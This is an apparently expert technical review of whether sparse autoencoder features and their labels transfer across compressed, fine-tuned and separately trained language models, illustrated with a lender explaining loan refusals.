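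They then matched features between SAEs trained on the original and pruned models by comparing writing directions. After Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 85% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 35% of the most frequent fifth. This is encouraging for a rare feature like "recent missed payments". However, ablating the 100 best-matched features changed predictions about as much as ablating the 100 worst-matched, so a good match didn't indicate a larger effect on the output.

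### Quantised models

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) followed individual features more directly. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer bits, kept the official SAE fixed, and correlated each feature's activity across 500,000 tokens before and after rounding. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Correlation below 0.5 |
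|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than before compression, but almost a fifth of the features no longer met the threshold. At 6 bits, perplexity was only 4% higher, but about half of the features had failed. A lender that checked only the compressed model's predictions would have missed these failures.

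Features with high peak activity were much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Duan used the simplest form of rounding, and more careful methods such as GPTQ and AWQ may preserve more features at 4 bits. The results also cover only features active on more than one token in 1,000, which may exclude a feature for missed payments.

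### Medical and financial models

The medical evidence is recent and mostly concerns broad topics. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) applied existing Qwen and Gemma SAEs to 11 models, including medical fine-tunes. It used hospital discharge summaries in 17 diagnostic categories, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. For each category, the study looked for the single feature that best separated that category's summaries from the rest. In the Qwen family, these features had AUCs of 0.80–0.92. AUC is the chance that a random summary from the category activates the feature more strongly than one from outside it.

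This shows that an old dictionary can contain useful features for a medical model, but not that the old labels still hold, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the features by their activity on the new notes. They also trained a new SAE on one medical model, II-Medical-8B, and used it to calculate a direction for each category. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those from the parent model's SAE. Each direction combines many features, so individual features could change considerably while the combined direction stayed similar.

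*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemma Scope 2 SAE applied to MedGemma-4B had an FVU of 0.28% on 100 medical prompts and 0.26% on general prompts. Given the Gemma 3 pruning result, even an FVU this low is weak evidence that the features kept their meaning. In the same validation, one feature was far more active on medical text than on general text, but a triage explanation needs much finer distinctions, such as between current chest pain and a history of it.

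No published study appears to reuse a base model's SAE on a finance-tuned language model. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) applies SAEs to financial research, but it uses the general chat model Gemma 2 9B and an SAE trained on that same model. A lender with a fine-tuned credit model would therefore have to measure for itself how often the "recent missed payments" feature is active on the right files, and repeat the measurement on the compressed version if it uses that for decisions.

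## Can features be mapped from one separately trained model to another?

The old SAE needs a mapping between the two models' activations before it can run on a separately trained model. Researchers can learn this mapping from ordinary text with little compute, and it transfers many features. However, it is much less reliable for any individual feature, which is a problem for loan explanations because they depend on specific features.

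### Do models converge on the same representations?

Features can be mapped between two models only if the models represent similar concepts in a similar arrangement. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, predicts that models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger and better trained, even across different architectures and between text and image models.

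Researchers have not settled how widely separately trained models share features. The strongest version of the hypothesis is that every good model contains the same ones. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely and rely on a weaker claim, that related models share enough features for a simple map to transfer them. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) maps features between model families but leaves open how widely the hypothesis holds.

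Even strong support for the weak version wouldn't be enough for an audit. Two models could match on most concepts and still differ on missed payments, so evidence about the average feature is only weak evidence about the feature the lender cites.

### Matching two existing dictionaries

An early test for convergence compared existing SAEs. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own. They discarded three groups of pairs: those whose top tokens were mostly non-content tokens such as punctuation and padding, those with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and those in which several features shared one partner. Between 10% and 30% of the pairs remained,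 typically about 20%.

Next, they checked whether the writing directions of the remaining features were arranged similarly in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate most strongly and averages the correlations. For one middle layer from each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. A second measure, which is high if features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. The two sets of directions therefore line up well after a linear map rotates and stretches them, but the distances between features agree much less.

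The results also depended on the topic. Features for countries scored 0.72 on SVCCA between two small Pythia models. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B they scored 0.39, which wasn't clearly better than random pairing (p = 0.07).

These scores cover only about a fifth of pairs, those that passed a filter for shared keywords, so they overstate how similar the full dictionaries are. Rare features are especially hard to match because the Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would have been active about twice, too few times for a meaningful correlation. Matching also requires an SAE for each model, so it could save the lender the cost of labeling features but not of training the SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn all the same features either, so a missing match may not reflect a difference between the models.

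### Stitching one model to another

The stitch of Chen and colleagues doesn't need an SAE on the target. Let $x$ be the source model's activation for a token and $y$ the target's activation for the same token, where the target is the larger model. One affine map goes up from source to target, and another goes down:

$$T_\uparrow(x) = Ux + u, \qquad T_\downarrow(y) = Dy + d$$

$U$ and $D$ are matrices, and $u$ and $d$ are constants. Training adjusts all four to minimise the following sum over many tokens, where MSE is the mean squared error:

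$$\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(x),\, y) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(y),\, x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x)),\, x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(y)),\, y)$$

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two are the inversion penalty, which keeps an activation close to its original value after it passes through both maps. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. They trained the maps on web text and left out special tokens. To choose the layers, they fixed one in the smaller model and took the layer of the larger model that matched it best on SVCCA.

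To apply the source SAE to the target, one could send $y$ down, run the SAE, and send the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps collapse into a single new SAE. Write the source SAE as $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $\sigma$ is its sparsity rule. Substituting $x = Dy + d$ gives

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}D\,y + W_{\text{enc}}d + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

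$$\hat{y} = U(W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}) + u = UW_{\text{dec}}\,z + Ub_{\text{dec}} + u$$

The transferred SAE therefore has these weights, with the sparsity rule unchanged:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}D, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}d + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = UW_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = Ub_{\text{dec}} + u$$

The down map determines when a feature is active in the target, and the up map determines which direction it writes. A feature can therefore be active on the right loan files and still write the wrong direction. The inversion penalty also follows from the formulas. If the source SAE were perfect, the only error left in $\hat{y}$ would come from mapping from the target to the source and back.

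Mapping Gemma 2 9B's activations to Gemma 2 2B's space and back, with no SAE involved, raised the 9B model's cross-entropy on web text from 2.36 to 2.66. The round trip therefore loses some of the information the 9B model uses for its predictions.

### A dimension that no transferred feature detects

The hand-worked dictionary from the first section had three features, A, B and C, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $k = 1$. Suppose the target's activations have three numbers. The first is twice the source's first number, the second equals the source's second number, and the third holds something that the source doesn't represent. With the constants at zero, the maps are

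$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the formulas give these directions in the target:

| Feature | Detecting direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0.3, 0.8, 0) | (1.2, 0.8, 0) |

C's two directions were identical in the source model but differ after the transfer, so the transfer needs both maps. The third number in every direction is zero.

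Suppose two applicants have each missed a payment. One still owes the money, and the target's activation for the relevant token is $(2, 2, 0)$. The other has since repaid it, and the activation is $(2, 2, 3)$. The down map turns both activations into $(1, 2)$. The scores are therefore 1, 2 and 2.2, as in the first section, and only C is active. The reconstruction is $(2.64, 1.76, 0)$ in both cases, with a squared error of 0.47 for the first applicant and 9.47 for the second.

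The model might reject one applicant and accept the other because of the third number, yet the transferred features would be identical for both. Ablation and steering wouldn't reveal this, because no feature can change the third number. The FVU might not reveal it either, because if the third number were 3 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest, it would add only 0.009 to the average squared error.

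Real transfers have the same limit on a larger scale. Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304 numbers and Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584, so at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger model have no effect on any transferred feature. Since training minimises squared error, the lost dimensions tend to be the ones that vary little in web text. They could easily include those that encode a distinction that matters mainly in loan files.

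### How well the transferred SAEs work

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models. The table compares each SAE on the model it was trained on with its transferred version on the target model, before any further training.

| | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU on source | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| FVU on target | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Rise in cross-entropy on source | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
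| Rise in cross-entropy on target | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In the Gemma pair, the FVU doubled. Cross-entropy on the 9B model rose enough to reduce the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about 43% of its original value, compared with 61% for the original SAE on the 2B model. The comparison isn't exact, because it doesn't include a native SAE for the 9B model, which may be harder to reconstruct even with its own SAE. Still, the loss is far larger than the few per cent that Galichin and colleagues found when they moved SAEs from base models to chat models.

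The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training a native one. In the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the compute for the stitch, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not the compute for the source SAE or for collecting the activations. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but not on Gemma. For small dictionaries, the stitch used more compute than it saved.

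During this further training, the features' writing directions turned less than they did from a random start, which suggests that the stitch had put them near their final positions. But they did turn, and the experiment didn't test whether the old labels still fitted, so a lender that took this route would have a native SAE with provisional labels.

### Which features survive the stitch

To find out which kinds of feature transfer well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that were active on every version of a sentence as structural (e.g. a feature for the last comma in a list) and all others as semantic (e.g. a feature for food). They then estimated how much each feature contributed to predicting the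 next token, and correlated these contributions between the source and the target.

In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. One likely reason is that structural features are active more often, so preserving them reduces the stitch's error most. The sorting into structural and semantic features was rough, since a feature active only on the word "But" would count as structural if every rewrite kept that word. Still, the "recent missed payments" feature is clearly semantic, so the lender can't assume it transferred well just because most features did.

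Steering showed a similar split. For each of 20 languages, Chen and colleagues took the average activation on text in that language and subtracted the average on English text. They added this direction to the activations while the model answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for the language. The directions came from example texts, not an SAE, but were mapped between models with the same stitch. The table gives the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were in the intended language.

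| Language | Direction from 9B itself | Direction transferred from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |

For French, the 9B model's own direction barely worked, but the transferred one worked. The same was true of Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, so the model's own directions were a poor standard of comparison for these languages. Transfer generally worked better for languages that are common in web text. If the same holds for other concepts, specialised financial and medical concepts will transfer worse than everyday ones.

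Steering was weaker again when Chen and colleagues tried to make chat models follow formatting instructions. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which the stitch wasn't trained on, though some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples. This possibility matters for a lender that reads its recommendation from a chat model's reply, because those tokens come immediately before the reply.

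Chen and colleagues also trained small classifiers on a few SAE features in Pythia 70M and applied them to the transferred features in Pythia 160M, using eight datasets. Most worked without retraining, but those for code and language did badly until they were retrained on the larger model. In those cases, the transferred features evidently still held the information, but the classifiers' old weights and cut-offs no longer suited them. A lender that uses a cut-off to decide when to cite a feature would likewise need to reset it for the target model.

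One feature kept its original effect after transfer but also gained the opposite effect. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and a head that has no relevant information to move often puts its attention on the first token of the text. A feature in GPT-2 small caused one later head to attend to the first token. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious. An auditor who tested only the first of these heads would have correctly concluded that the feature's effect had survived, but would have missed the opposite effect on the second.

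All of these results come from tests on general web text, using pairs of models from the same family that share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The stitch is trained on pairs of activations for the same token, so it can't be applied directly to two models that split text differently. Moving a feature from Gemma to a lender's Llama model would need another method.

### Mapping a new model onto a labelled atlas

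Puri and colleagues avoid the tokenizer problem by comparing whole sentences. Their "Concept Atlas" is a labelled Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They ran 500,000 sentences through Gemma and through a second model, and for each sentence they kept only the highest activity of each feature or unit. This gives a table $A_c$ for the atlas and a table $A_s$ for the new model, with one row per sentence in each. They then looked for a matrix $T$ that solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

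$$\min_T\ \|A_s - A_c T^\top\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad TT^\top = I$$

Each row of $T$ describes one unit of the new model as a mixture of atlas features. The constraint keeps the rows perpendicular and of length one, so the map can turn the space but not stretch it. Ordinary regression solves the same problem without the constraint. To look up a concept such as chess, the user sets the atlas's chess features to one and all others to zero, then compares this query with every row of $T$. The similarities show which units are most closely related to chess and together form a direction for steering.

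The most informative test for an auditor used 100 random atlas features. For each feature, Puri and colleagues ranked 500,000 new sentences by how well they matched the translated direction in the new model, then checked whether the sentences that activate the original feature came first. Average precision was 0.36 to 0.49 across GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. The features do transfer across model families and tokenizers, but averaged over the possible cut-offs, half or more of the sentences above the cut-off didn't activate the original feature. If a translated "recent missed payments" direction performed like this, it couldn't support a statement of reasons to an applicant.

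Puri and colleagues got a much higher score in another test. They had a language model write 20 sentences for each of 454 units in Llama, ran the sentences through the atlas, and used the result as a query. The correct unit nearly always ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (the average of one divided by the correct unit's rank). Regression scored 0.03 on the same data. However, the test included only units with reliable labels whose sentences activated them more than they activated any other unit in Llama. It shows that the map can find concepts that are already easy to find, and a lender can't assume that its own concept is one of them.

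The translated directions also worked for steering. On a version of the FADE faithfulness score that runs up to 100, they scored 27–55 at single layers of the Llama chat model and 85 when applied to five layers at once. Puri and colleagues also built steering directions from example sentences, both directly in Llama and in the atlas. The ones translated from the atlas averaged about 32, which is 5.6 points below those built in Llama, though the gap at one middle layer was over 14 points. The concepts were broad themes such as gardening and video games, and in the main steering test nine of the ten queries combined at least 14 atlas features. The results therefore don't show that a single, narrow feature can be steered this way.

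Even a good translation would be only a direction, without a sparsity rule. It would give every text a score but wouldn't determine when the concept is present, so it wouldn't be a feature in the usual sense.

### What Gallifant and colleagues transferred

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports cross-model transfer from Gemma 2 2B to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but neither an SAE nor its features were transferred between the models.

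The 9B model answered factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer as correct or incorrect. Gallifant and colleagues then ran the questions through the 2B model with its own SAE and recorded each feature as 1 if its total activity was above 1, and 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these values to predict whether the 9B model had answered correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 80% when the question included the right supporting passage, and fell by about 20% when the passage was missing or altered. The 2B model's features predicted the 9B model's success nearly as well as the 9B model's own features did, and sometimes better.

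One plausible explanation is that the 2B features record what makes a question hard for both models. They could then predict the larger model's mistakes even if that model had no matching features.

This makes the result most relevant to the lender that rents a closed model. The lender could run loan files through an open model and train a classifier on the features to predict the closed model's refusals. If "recent missed payments" received a large weight, the lender would learn that refusals tend to go with missed payments. That would help it review its decisions as a whole, but it wouldn't explain why the closed model refused a particular applicant.

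### Using one model to describe another's features

*SAEVerbalizer*, the method from the first section that puts a feature's direction into words, uses a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B as its largest verbaliser. This model receives a feature's writing direction as an addition to its own activations at layer 16, and then writes a label. To describe features from Gemma 3 1B or 4B, it needs an adapter, which is an affine map $Wx + b$ trained on pairs of activations for the same tokens. The constant has no effect on a feature's direction $v$, because

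$$\big(W(h + v) + b\big) - \big(Wh + b\big) = Wv$$

for any activation $h$. A stitch treats writing directions in the same way. The method ignores the detecting direction, however, so the verbaliser has no direct information about which texts activate the feature. It learned to write labels from Neuronpedia's, which do describe those texts, and has to infer the connection.

Even without an adapter, the 27B verbaliser agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for only 52–56% of new features sampled from its own model's whole dictionary, and those labels had already passed a quality filter. An adapter adds another possible source of error, and the models it connects belong to one family and share a tokenizer.

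There is much less evidence for using verbalisers across model families. In an informal experiment, one independent researcher used a linear map to transfer 45 features from Qwen 2.5 7B to a verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B. On average, the Gemma verbaliser's description of a feature was closer to the Qwen verbaliser's description of the same feature than to its descriptions of other features. But a feature for preparing food was described as one for preparing mushrooms, and nothing in the description suggested that it was too narrow. A feature for "missed payments" could similarly be described as "missed mortgage payments", and the lender would discover the mistake only by checking the feature on files with other kinds of debt.

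## Can several models share one set of features?

Matching and stitching both start from a dictionary trained on a single model. A shared dictionary learns one list of features from several models at once, so that feature 8,319 ideally means the same thing in all of them. A lender could then have experts check the "recent missed payments" feature once and look up the same feature number in its next model. How much the feature reveals about a decision depends on which models' activations determine whether it is active. Some shared dictionaries don't use the activations of the model that made the decision to determine this.

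### Crosscoders and features that only looked new

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024, both to follow features across a model's layers and to compare models. In the version that Minder and colleagues study, one encoder takes the activations of a base model and its chat version for the same text and produces a single activity $z_j$ for each feature. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations:

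$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature therefore has one activity but two writing directions. If a feature is useful only for rebuilding the chat model, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Earlier work took such "chat-only" features to be concepts that fine-tuning had added. Minder and colleagues showed that this was often wrong, because of the sparsity penalty in the original design:

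$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero, an effect called Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and should contribute 0.9 to the base activation and 3 to the chat activation, with $\lambda = 2$. For a true contribution $c$, training picks the length $\ell$ that minimises $(c - \ell)^2 + 2\ell$. The best length is $c - 1$, or zero if $c$ is below 1. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 2 and the base direction gets zero, so a concept that is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model looks absent from the base model.

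The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features (Latent Decoupling). The penalty for one shared feature is $z\|d^{\text{base}}\| + z\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same activity add up to the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they measured how well a chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They found the number that scales the feature's chat direction to best fit the base activations, did the same for the chat activations, and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example above, the ratio is $0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3$, which is the true relative strength. The same test reveals shrinkage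 when applied to the base model's reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to its reconstruction.

On Gemma 2 2B, the original design produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed these tests. When Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activities across a batch of texts, most of the resulting chat-only features passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and it discourages splitting a concept because that uses two of the limited places instead of one. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned for medicine and for reasoning.

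They also tested whether the features affected the output. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of each response, the more one-sided half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, the full dictionary closed only 59%. Adding instead the part of the chat activation that the dictionary did not reconstruct worked slightly better, so the features did not capture much of what fine-tuning changed.

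A lender that compared its fine-tuned model with the base model in this way couldn't tell from the results whether a "new" feature was a new concept or an old one that had become active on different files. Both models' activations also feed into the single activity $z_j$, so an active feature doesn't by itself show which model responded to the text.

### USAE and SPARC

A crosscoder also needs every model to process every text. Two methods from vision and multimodal research instead give each model its own encoder and decoder. USAE (Thasarathan et al., 2025) randomly picks one model to encode each training batch, and every decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations from that code. SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi et al., 2026) adds up the models' scores for each feature and activates the features with the highest totals in all the models.

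Ognev and colleagues trained USAE and SPARC on language models, using their own version of USAE because no code was available. USAE explained 76% of the variance, but the median correlation between a feature's activity in two models was zero. SPARC explained 73% when features were selected jointly across models and 61% when they were selected separately for each model. For Gemma alone, it explained only 25%. About 7,600 of SPARC's features, roughly a quarter of its dictionary, agreed across models, but the rest did not. Ognev and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and neither USAE nor SPARC was designed for language models, so these results may not show either method at its best.

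### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE jointly on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which all come from different developers and have different tokenizers. They designed it to work on one model at a time after training.

The first step is to line up the tokens, since one model may store "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". The procedure goes through the text in all four models in parallel. Where the tokens differ, it keeps extending whichever piece of text is shortest until all four match. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of the piece. About 93% of pieces were a single token in every model. The procedure fails on a passage if a piece exceeds 16 tokens, which happened in only 9 of about 11,500 passages. Two of the nine contained unbroken strings of 17 digits, so a lender that trained on files with long account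 numbers could see more failures.

The SharedSAE procedure skips the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, as does the stitch training in the previous section. SharedSAE features therefore need a separate test on those tokens, especially since Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only features were active mainly on them.

Next, the models vote on which features to use. Model $m$ has its own encoder, which gives it a list of scores $a_m$ over the shared features. Each list is divided by its length, and TopK picks the winners from the sum:

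$$a_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^m_{\text{enc}}(x_m - b_m) + b_{\text{lat}}\big), \qquad I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

Suppose two models score three features, and only two features can be selected. The first model's scores are $(3, 4, 0)$ and the second's are $(400, 0, 300)$. Adding these directly gives $(403, 4, 300)$, which selects the first and third features, the two that the second model scores highest. Dividing each list by its norm gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The totals are then $(1.4, 0.8, 0.6)$, which selects the first two features. Each model keeps its original scores for the selected features, so the second model has 400 for the first feature and 0 for the second. This kind of imbalance occurred in an early version of the experiment, where Gemma had 93% of the voting weight without the division.

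On half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone. This technique, called model dropout, trains each encoder to work without the others. In the same early version, when Gemma selected the features alone, its reconstruction score was 0.155 without model dropout and 0.727 with it.

The loss then ties the meaning of each feature number together across the $N$ models:

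$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'})$$

$E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. A small extra term, omitted here, keeps unused features from dying out. The first sum covers each model's reconstruction of itself. The second covers cross-reconstruction, in which one model's decoder rebuilds that model's activation from another model's rescaled scores. If feature 8,319 stood for missed payments in Llama and for geology in Qwen, Qwen's decoder would rebuild Qwen's activations badly from Llama's scores.

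To add a new model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze the existing dictionary and train only a new encoder, decoder and constants. The original models' votes determine the target selection for each token, except that half the time the new model again selects alone. Each existing feature number keeps its label.

### How much the four models share

The table compares the methods on their average results for the four models. Each model selected its own features where the method allows it.

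| | Explained variance | CE recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | 0.869 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the native SAEs' explained variance. Its FVU is 0.197 instead of 0.169, so it leaves about 17% more of the variance unexplained, and it disturbs the models' predictions about 20% more. These losses are small compared with those of the stitched SAEs in the previous section, though the stitched SAEs were moved between different models and had no further training.

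Sharing features doesn't reduce the training required. The four-model SharedSAE has as many trainable parameters as four native SAEs of the same width. Adding a model to the frozen dictionary took 45–49 minutes on one GPU in the main tests, but the new model still needed its own encoder and decoder. Sharing could reduce the labeling and expert checking needed, so it's important to know whether the features really match.

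With SharedSAE, the median correlation between a feature's activity in two models was 0.785 when each model selected its features independently, compared with 0.428 for native SAEs matched after training. The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Each model had 128 active features per token, but on average only 59 of them were active in all four models. For a typical feature, two models shared about 31 of the 50 tokens that activated it most strongly.

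About 3% of the features had correlations near zero, and most of these were rare. The models selected them a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for features with correlations above 0.5. A feature for missed payments would probably also be rare in the educational web text on which Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary, so the average correlation is a poor guide to that feature's correlation.

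Part of the agreement also comes from the loss, which directly rewards models for using features in the same way. When Ognev and colleagues removed cross-reconstruction in an early version, the correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698. Agreement did hold up on Wikipedia, which the dictionary hadn't seen, with a median correlation of 0.72. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains for agreement even more directly. It gives each model private features alongside the shared ones, and its loss rewards pairs of models for activating the same shared features with similar strength. High agreement from this method would be weaker evidence that the models represent the same concept, because the encoders were trained to produce it.

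Models added after training give a fairer test of whether features can be shared. When one of the four models was held out and added later, reconstruction reached 97–98% of the native level if the new model alone chose the active features. Reconstruction also reached 97% of the native level for Qwen3.5 2B, which has a different architecture, and slightly exceeded it for Hunyuan 1.8B and the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B. The evidence that features kept their meaning in these three models comes from six features, which were active in similar contexts in the old and new models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* maps every model's activations into a common space, then trains a single SAE there. The overlap between active features was no lower for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE, than for the models that were.

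### Labels that transfer

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 shared features and scored their labels with FADE. For each feature, they wrote one label from examples pooled across the models and a separate label from each model's own examples. The main comparison includes only labels with a clarity of at least 0.9.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
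| Native SAE, Qwen3 | 0.975 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.333 | 7.4% |
| Native SAE, Llama 3.2 | 0.962 | 0.558 | 0.431 | 0.403 | 9.4% |
| Native SAE, OLMo 2 | 0.954 | 0.583 | 0.373 | 0.320 | 4.1% |
| Native SAE, Gemma 3 | 0.970 | 0.625 | 0.451 | 0.414 | 10.2% |
| Pooled label, where it passed | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 | 10.6% |
| Pooled label that passed in any model, scored on all | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 17.2% |
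| Clearest single-model label, scored on all | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.422 | 0.205 | 30.0% |

The bottom two rows show the transfer test. Labels that were clear in one model were only slightly worse on average across all four. These averages appear to include the model in which the label first passed, so the scores on the other three are probably somewhat lower.

The low pass rates in the last column limit what these results prove. Only 4–10% of the native labels passed the clarity threshold, and about 83% of the pooled labels didn't pass in any model. If the native tests also used about 100 features per model, each native row depends on only four to ten labels. The shared features' lower faithfulness wasn't statistically significant, but a test with so few labels could easily miss a real difference.

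Many of the labels, such as "prepositions and articles" and "word-initial uppercase fragment", would be useless in an explanation even if they transferred perfectly. One feature was labelled "marijuana or drug-related terms" from Qwen's examples and "food or drug-related terms" from OLMo's. If the label on a lender's feature varied in the same way between "missed payments" and "payments", the lender could give an applicant a different reason.

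When Ognev and colleagues removed the clarity filter, clarity, responsiveness and purity each had a correlation of about 0.9 between models, so a label's scores in one model are a good guide to its scores in another. The scores could still be low, since a label that scores poorly in every model also contributes to a high correlation.

They got better results when they selected features more carefully. They chose 90 features, most of them with well-correlated activity and wide use, and had each one labeled separately from each model's examples. For 88 of them, all four labels named the same concept. Searching for particular concepts was harder. They started from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier studies and looked for features that responded to them in all four models. Most candidates failed, some because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept. They describe six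 features in detail. A lender would face the same difficulty, because it needs a particular concept and can't choose whichever features happen to transfer well.

### Shared meaning without shared function

Faithfulness was the only FADE score that didn't correlate well between models, at 0.37 for pooled labels and 0.46 for the clearest single-model labels. Ognev and colleagues conclude that a feature can be active in similar contexts in two models but have different effects in each.

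To test this more directly, the researchers added each of 280 selected features to every model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, where 1 means identical lists, while mismatched features had an overlap of zero. The true similarity is higher, because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese words for the same idea in Qwen.

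Steering 12 labelled features gave similar results. Steering at twice a feature's typical strong activity raised the share of texts expressing its concept by 0.30–0.42 but made the writing less coherent. Features for topics such as geology worked in all four models, while those for month names and citation years did not work in any model at any strength. A lender that had used ablation to show that "recent missed payments" influences refusals in one model would therefore need to repeat the experiment in the next, even if the feature had the same number and an accurate label in both.

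There is little evidence about how well shared features work in models of the size lenders and hospitals are likely to use. SharedSAE's main results come from base models with one to two billion parameters, tested on English text at a single layer about 85% of the way through each model.

### Reference Feature Atlases

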